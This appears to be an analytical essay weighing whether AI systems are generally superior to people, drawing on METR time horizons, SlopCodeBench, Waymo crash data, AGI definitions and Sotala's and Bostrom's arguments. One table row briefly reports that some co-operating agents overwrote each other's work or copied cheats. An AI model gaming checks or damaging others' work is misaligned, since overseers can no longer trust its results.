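A programmer's work can deteriorate even if no single step is plainly wrong. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this by asking a model to write a program and then extend its own code each time new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 20 problems with 93 stages in total, and none of the 11 models tested completed any problem from start to finish.

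The code became more repetitive in about 90% of runs. In 80%, more of its complexity ended up in a few tangled functions, which makes later changes harder. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but did not stop the decline. Each new version builds on the shortcuts in the last, much as old mistakes affected the running total. Here, though, a version can pass its tests and still make the next one worse.

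For comparison, the researchers followed 20 open-source projects written by people and found that their quality stayed roughly flat over time. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because projects that survive for years tend to be well kept and several people usually review each change, whereas the models had no reviewer. The study also did not ask programmers to work through the same 20 problems as the models.

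### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of the length of tasks a model can handle. This measure, called the time horizon, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. It then runs a model about six times on each task and fits a curve:

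chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^*b*)

The constant *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the human time equals the horizon, the chance is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is. It does not mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours, as people often assume. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. The 28.7 hours that one team of agents spent on Fermat's Last Theorem is a running time, so it doesn't give a time horizon either.

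| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

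METR calculated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, using models up to Opus 4.5. The intervals for the last two models are very wide because the test had become too easy. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails in order to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

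Harder tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

### How far to trust the horizon

Several statisticians and critics have reanalyzed METR's data, and the estimated speed of progress is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

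METR's curve also assumes that multiplying the human time by ten makes a task harder by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption for 26 models and found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes were nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

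METR averages the times of only successful human attempts, so a task on which half the experts gave up can look as short as one that everybody finished. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that noise in the human times may have inflated the leading models' horizons, and that correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%. An estimate such as 16 hours is best read as somewhere between one working day and several.

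In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard itself. He points out that a graph of what models do half the time doesn't show reliable performance, and that a lack of reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. By the formula for separate steps, if a model with a 16-hour horizon failed at a constant rate as it worked, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

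METR's results suggest that failures are spread unevenly across tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks are in the first third can rely on the model for them, but otherwise the odds of success are about even. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Marcus's complaint is therefore fair, and nobody has the data to answer it.

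### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to reveal much about jobs. A computer can score them automatically, they don't involve working with anyone else, and few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group. METR itself had already described most of the differences from real work, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

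METR has since made the test longer and messier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

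AI agents' success rates inside one company are lower than the benchmark would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real tasks AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

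Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of office work, but part of the gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures comes from the human times used for comparison. METR's experts know nothing about a project when they start, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's experts a day or more. The two sets of figures could then differ even if the models did equally well in both places.

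METR has also compared people and agents by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that human contestants need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve an already highly refined version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models gained nothing. People became better value than the AI at budgets from zero to $3,300, depending on the model. METR had seen the same pattern before, with agents ahead on small, cheap tasks and behind on long, hard projects. Newer models may have changed the point at which people pull ahead.

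### Steadiness at the wheel

Driving is much closer to Mackworth's test than programming is, because a driver has to watch for rare events for hours at a time. It is also one of the few physical skills for which researchers can compare machines and people over very long distances. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles. Waymo calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

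The comparison has weak points. Waymo's own researchers made it, although a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles reached similar results. Waymo also has to report even minor crashes, while people often don't call the police after one. The company therefore raises the human injury figures, because an estimated 32% of crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 70% instead of 80%, so the adjustment can't explain most of the difference.

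The cars also drive in areas that Waymo has mapped in detail, and remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. The result therefore applies to the whole service on those streets, and is weak evidence of how the same software would perform on a snowy mountain road. Deaths are too rare to compare, because at the American average of roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, only one or two would be expected in 127 million miles.

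Critics also point out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober, rested driver would be much harder to beat. That driver is the right standard for comparing people and machines at their best, but the average is fairer for comparing steadiness, because lapses are part of how people drive. Much of Waymo's advantage may come from having no tired or drunk drivers.

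Software repeats its mistakes steadily. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. Five were in November, after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it, and in December the company issued a recall to correct the fault across its fleet. Such a fault can affect every car that runs the software until engineers find a fix. They can then send the fix to all the cars, whereas a fine for passing a school bus may change how one person drives.

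## Do these advantages make machines generally superior?

Waymo's cars seem to crash less often than human drivers, but driving more safely doesn't make them generally superior to people. Language models make the question harder, because a single model can recall more written facts than any person, play unfamiliar games well and work without tiring. Whether that makes it generally superior depends on how we combine its scores on different tasks.

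### One set of scores, three verdicts

Suppose a test measures four abilities on a scale from 0 to 100, with these invented scores.

| | Recalling facts | Learning a new game | Remembering last month's work | Staying attentive | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Model | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 10 |

The model has the better average score, but the person has the better lowest score. Under a third rule, dominance, one side must be at least as good as the other at everything and better at something, and neither side meets that standard here.

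The average also depends on the weights. If remembering last month's work counted for more than about 34% of the total, instead of 25%, the person would have the higher average.

Averaging the scores works when one ability can make up for another, as when a clerk with a poor memory for prices can look them up quickly. If a job fails whenever any part of it fails, the lowest score is the better measure. Dominance requires being at least as good at everything, so hardly anyone is superior to anyone else by that standard, since even a surgeon who is better than a violinist at everything else is still worse at the violin.

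### What researchers have meant by general intelligence

The broadest definition of intelligence comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which treats it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and measures it as a weighted average of performance across them. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent.

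universal intelligence = sum over all computable environments of [2^(−*K*) × expected total reward]

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that could produce the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

Nobody can use this formula to compare a person with GPT-6 Astra, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning it into a practical test is hard. The weights are also disputable. They rely on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.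 Describing an accounts office would take a very long program, so the formula would give almost no weight to competence in one.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more familiar standard, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10%, using a theory that psychologists built from a century of mental tests. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The storage tasks include naming a person the model met yesterday and summarizing the end of a story from the day before.

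That result is now old. In August 2026, the copy of the project's website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. On a different composite index from Epoch AI, a research organization, GPT-5 scored 150 and Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. This index ranks models against one another, so it doesn't measure how far any of them is from human performance.

A current model with a notes file could probably answer some of the storage questions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a long context window or a search tool can hide a missing ability. Their objection is fair when judging what the model itself can do, but weaker when judging whether a person or a model would do a job better, because people also use external aids such as diaries.

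The score is also capped, so a model that knows a thousand times as much as a well-educated adult gets the same 10% for knowledge as one that matches the adult. The score can therefore show where a model falls short of people, but it can't establish that a model is superior.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average lets strengths hide a complete failure. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's total score of 58% using stricter kinds of mean. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gave 16%. The harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, gave 0%.

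The 16% depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. A number ten times larger would have given about 20%. But Fourati's broader point is sound. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for storage, its average would have risen only to 61%, while its geometric mean would have jumped to about 55%.

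A severe gap in memory can leave much of a person's intelligence intact and still rule out most jobs. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored 112 on an IQ test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that a system unable to retain anything between sessions could still count as generally intelligent, which Reynolds (2025) doubts in *From Checklists to Clusters*.

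François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills over a range of tasks, allowing for what it already knew, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. On this view, skill is only the output of intelligence, and anyone with enough training data can produce a skilled system.

Astra now plays ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. Whether that makes it the more efficient learner depends on how we count its pretraining. People look far more efficient if the trillions of tokens count as experience, but Astra may be ahead if they count as a starting endowment, like the one evolution gave people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the problem that tests of this kind may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

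OpenAI's charter defines AGI by an economic standard, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that nobody can assess this, because the list of jobs keeps growing. Prices also change. If machines make bookkeeping almost free, it becomes a smaller part of valuable work, and whatever people still do better becomes a larger part. On present evidence, machines don't meet the standard. OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and much paid work is physical.

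### The case for machine superiority

The fullest early case for machines, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), predates large language models. It covers any mind that might run on a computer, including software copies of human brains. Some of the advantages are easy to calculate. A mind that thinks 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking each year. Raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, while copying a digital mind would cost only the hardware to run it.

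| Advantage | Sotala's reasoning | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A new copy needs only hardware | Strong: Anthropic ran 1,000 agents on one proof |
| Perfect co-operation | Copies can share a goal, so none has a reason to shirk | Mixed: agents divided up huge projects, but some overwrote each other's work or copied cheats |
| Sharing skills | A mind could pass on a skill as a self-contained module | Weak: merging finished models rarely improved them by more than 1% |
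| No boredom or fatigue | Designers need not build them in | Strong, although a model's mistakes can spoil its later work |
| Freedom from human biases | A digital mind could replace faulty rules of thumb | Weak: models guess when they don't know, and often share the same wrong answer |
| Self-improvement | A digital mind could edit its own code | Mixed: models do part of AI research, but most deployed models keep fixed weights |

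Sotala was careful about what such a list would prove, and distinguished intelligence from "optimization power", the overall ability to achieve goals, which also depends on allies and resources. A thousand copies of a mediocre lawyer may win more cases than one excellent lawyer, even though none of the copies is a better lawyer. Sotala called it an open question how far digital minds could realize the advantages. Nearly all the advantages that don't depend on hardware rest on the assumption that such minds are easy to modify.

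Nick Bostrom developed the case in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he distinguished minds that think faster than people, large groups of minds that work together, and minds that can do things people can't do at all. He noted that electronic components can run ten million times faster than nerve cells. That figure is a poor guide to how fast a model works, since agents usually finish METR's tasks only several times faster than people. Bostrom also thought that digital minds would be easier to edit and duplicate, and that some could share memories. Hinton's argument about sharing weights is a more specific version of this.

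Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, offer a case for machine superiority that doesn't depend on cleverer models. They estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. After ten years at that rate, ten billion copies of a model could run for every one that can run today. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall to a quarter each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

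Genewein and colleagues stress how uncertain these extrapolations are. But the argument about cost is strong, because it relies on abilities that models already have. Their examples include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. If such work became cheap enough for anyone to buy, machines could take over much valuable work even if they remained worse than people at remembering what happened last month.

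### Can a machine have all the advantages at once?

Several of these advantages conflict with each other. Copies can share weight changes because they are identical, but this also means they make the same mistakes. Fixed weights keep a model from forgetting, but also from learning on the job. If each copy learned from its own office, the copies' weights would diverge, and a company could no longer serve them all cheaply from one set.

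Engineers can reduce these trade-offs. Cursor retrains a shared model several times a day, and some teams mix models from different companies. But although each advantage holds in some arrangement, it doesn't follow that one system can have them all.

People can also combine their abilities in organisations. Sotala discusses James Bach's argument that companies, universities and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would mainly increase their power. Sotala replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow and that small groups can take control of them for their own ends. Genewein and colleagues use organisations as their standard for superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

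A single person given the same aids as the model would have notes and a search engine. If they could also use the model, they could copy its answers and never do worse than it, but in practice people don't use it that well. When Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

### Is anyone's intelligence general?

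Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the comparison starts from a mistake. In a December 2025 dispute reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he called general intelligence an illusion. He argued that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive the problems they are unable to solve. One of his examples of a human limit is chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

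Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is good only by human standards, because ordinary computer programs beat him easily. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and every possible string is equally likely. For each string on which it guesses right, another is identical up to that point but continues with the other digit, so every method of prediction is right half the time.

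Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found people's invention of chess more remarkable than their imperfect play.

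LeCun's side has the stronger argument about Turing machines. Given enough time and memory, a cheap laptop could also run any program, but that doesn't make it intelligent. But the theorem proves less than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Real problems aren't a random draw from all possible ones, so a learner that exploits common patterns can do well on most problems it encounters. Legg and Hutter's formula gives extra weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

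Hassabis's point about invention still matters when comparing humans with machines, because a test usually measures how well a player follows rules that someone else wrote. METR's staff asked models to design tests for AI and found none of the tests useful.

If LeCun is right, "generally superior" has no clear meaning for people or machines, and either can be superior only at a specified range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues propose such a range, calling for AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do. That standard is demanding, and someone still has to decide what is important.

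Hassabis doesn't think machines have reached general intelligence either. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. At Google's developer conference later that year, he said AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder.

### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that it has. In an account for the University of California, Johnson explains their standard as breadth across many subjects and depth in each. Under this standard, a system doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject or work like a brain, because nobody demands those things of people.

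Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading models had reached the first two. The mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list make the third look much closer than it did in February.

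The argument is about equality, so someone could accept all of it and still deny that machines are superior. It also sets aside some of the abilities people are best at. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a collection of philosophers' reactions, Daniel Story complains that the comment starts from "almost all cognitive tasks" a human can do and later excludes those that involve moving a body. Will Conner objects that the comment too quickly dismisses the idea that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals.

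On learning, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equal at chess, but this wouldn't satisfy Chollet, who would expect the faster learner to learn the next game sooner too.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus criticizes the comment for equating success at particular tasks with intelligence and for changing what AGI has historically meant. The second criticism is hard to settle because researchers have never agreed on what AGI means.

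The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the first charge more precisely in the Daily Nous discussion. He imagines a look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible message. The table would pass any conversational test, but nobody would call it intelligent. So how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence about whether it is intelligent.

No language model could store a reply to every possible message, as such a table does. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are about 10^512 possible messages of 100 tokens, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill only 16 trillion bits. The model therefore has to work out most of its replies. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can be smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His example still shows that good answers alone can't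 prove understanding. So does the small model that could recite a sentence about an imaginary metal but often couldn't use it to answer a question.

### Performance and competence

Chaz Firestone, the psychologist who argued for "species-fair" comparisons, warned that performance can overstate or understate competence. For example, babies who don't reach for a hidden toy may still know it is there, as psychologists discovered by measuring how long babies look.

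One of his examples is that image classifiers sometimes label an abstract pattern as a familiar object. A classifier has to choose from a fixed set of labels, so it can't answer "an abstract pattern that looks a bit like a pinwheel", as a person could. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the classifier's label for such an image and a random one. They chose the classifier's label about three quarters of the time. Some of the apparent difference between people and machines had come from the answers each was allowed to give.

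Firestone suggested three remedies. Researchers can give machines human limits, for example by blurring the edges of an image as the eye does. They can give people the machine's limits, as in the experiment with labels. Or they can give each side a different task that draws on the same ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's low early score on ARC-AGI-3 was partly a failure of performance, since the score nearly tripled on the public games when OpenAI changed the settings but not the weights.

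The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability when it has only practised for the test. *Defining Intelligence* calls this "artificial achievement", comparing it to a pupil whose coaching raised an exam mark without raising general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones to catch this.

An employer may care only about performance under working conditions. But a claim of general superiority also covers tasks that nobody has tested, so it needs evidence of competence.

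### What counts as a fair human baseline?

A model can look superior because the people it was compared with were too few, careless or poorly chosen. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and found widespread shortcomings. They asked researchers to define which population the baseline represents, recruit a suitable sample, give people and models the same questions, and report the instructions, pay and time allowed. They also recommended checking whether participants had secretly used AI.

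Comparisons between people and models depend a good deal on how many people are tested. If five of ten people solve a puzzle, the true success rate in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. If 50 of 100 solve it, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A model that succeeds 65% of the time would clearly beat the human baseline only with the larger group.

A broad claim also requires a fair choice of tasks. Researchers tend to choose tasks that a computer can score, which favours programming and mathematics over settling a quarrel between colleagues. *Defining Intelligence* calls for the standards that psychologists apply to their own tests, such as reliability (a repeat test gives a similar result) and validity (the test measures what its name implies).

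### From the parts to the whole

People who argue that machines are generally superior usually list the ways machines outperform humans, then conclude that machines are better overall. That conclusion follows only with further premises.

These advantages would show that machines are generally superior only if the list were a fair sample of the abilities that matter. The results of 2026 are mostly evidence against this. Models improved fastest where a checker could score the answer, and did worse when METR's tasks called for judgement. Recent progress with robots has widened the sample, but there is no comparable test of what people know about their own offices and neighbours.

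For machines to be generally superior, their strengths must also make up for their weaknesses. The evidence on this is more favorable to machines than it was a year ago. Written records helped Astra play new games almost perfectly and helped a thousand agents finish a proof far too long for any one context window. But records can replace lasting memory only when someone can write the knowledge down, which rules out much of what a violinist or a nurse learns through practice.

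To show that machines are generally superior, one system has to achieve all the victories. "AI" often means whichever model did best on each test. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 recalled the most obscure facts, while Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers. The leading models are each strong enough in many areas that this doesn't defeat the case, but none holds every record.

For machines to be generally superior, the results should carry over to abilities outside the list. There is some basis for expecting this in people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the scores have in common the general factor, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this work. Models' scores also correlate with one another, but the exceptions can be extreme.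 Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, does well on ARC Prize's older puzzles but barely scores on its newer games, which would be very unusual in a person.

Finally, showing that machines are superior to people as a whole would require a fleet of copies to beat organisations of people with their own tools, archives and specialists across a wide range of work. The Fermat project came close to such a contest in one field, and its agents built on mathematics and computer code that people had already written.
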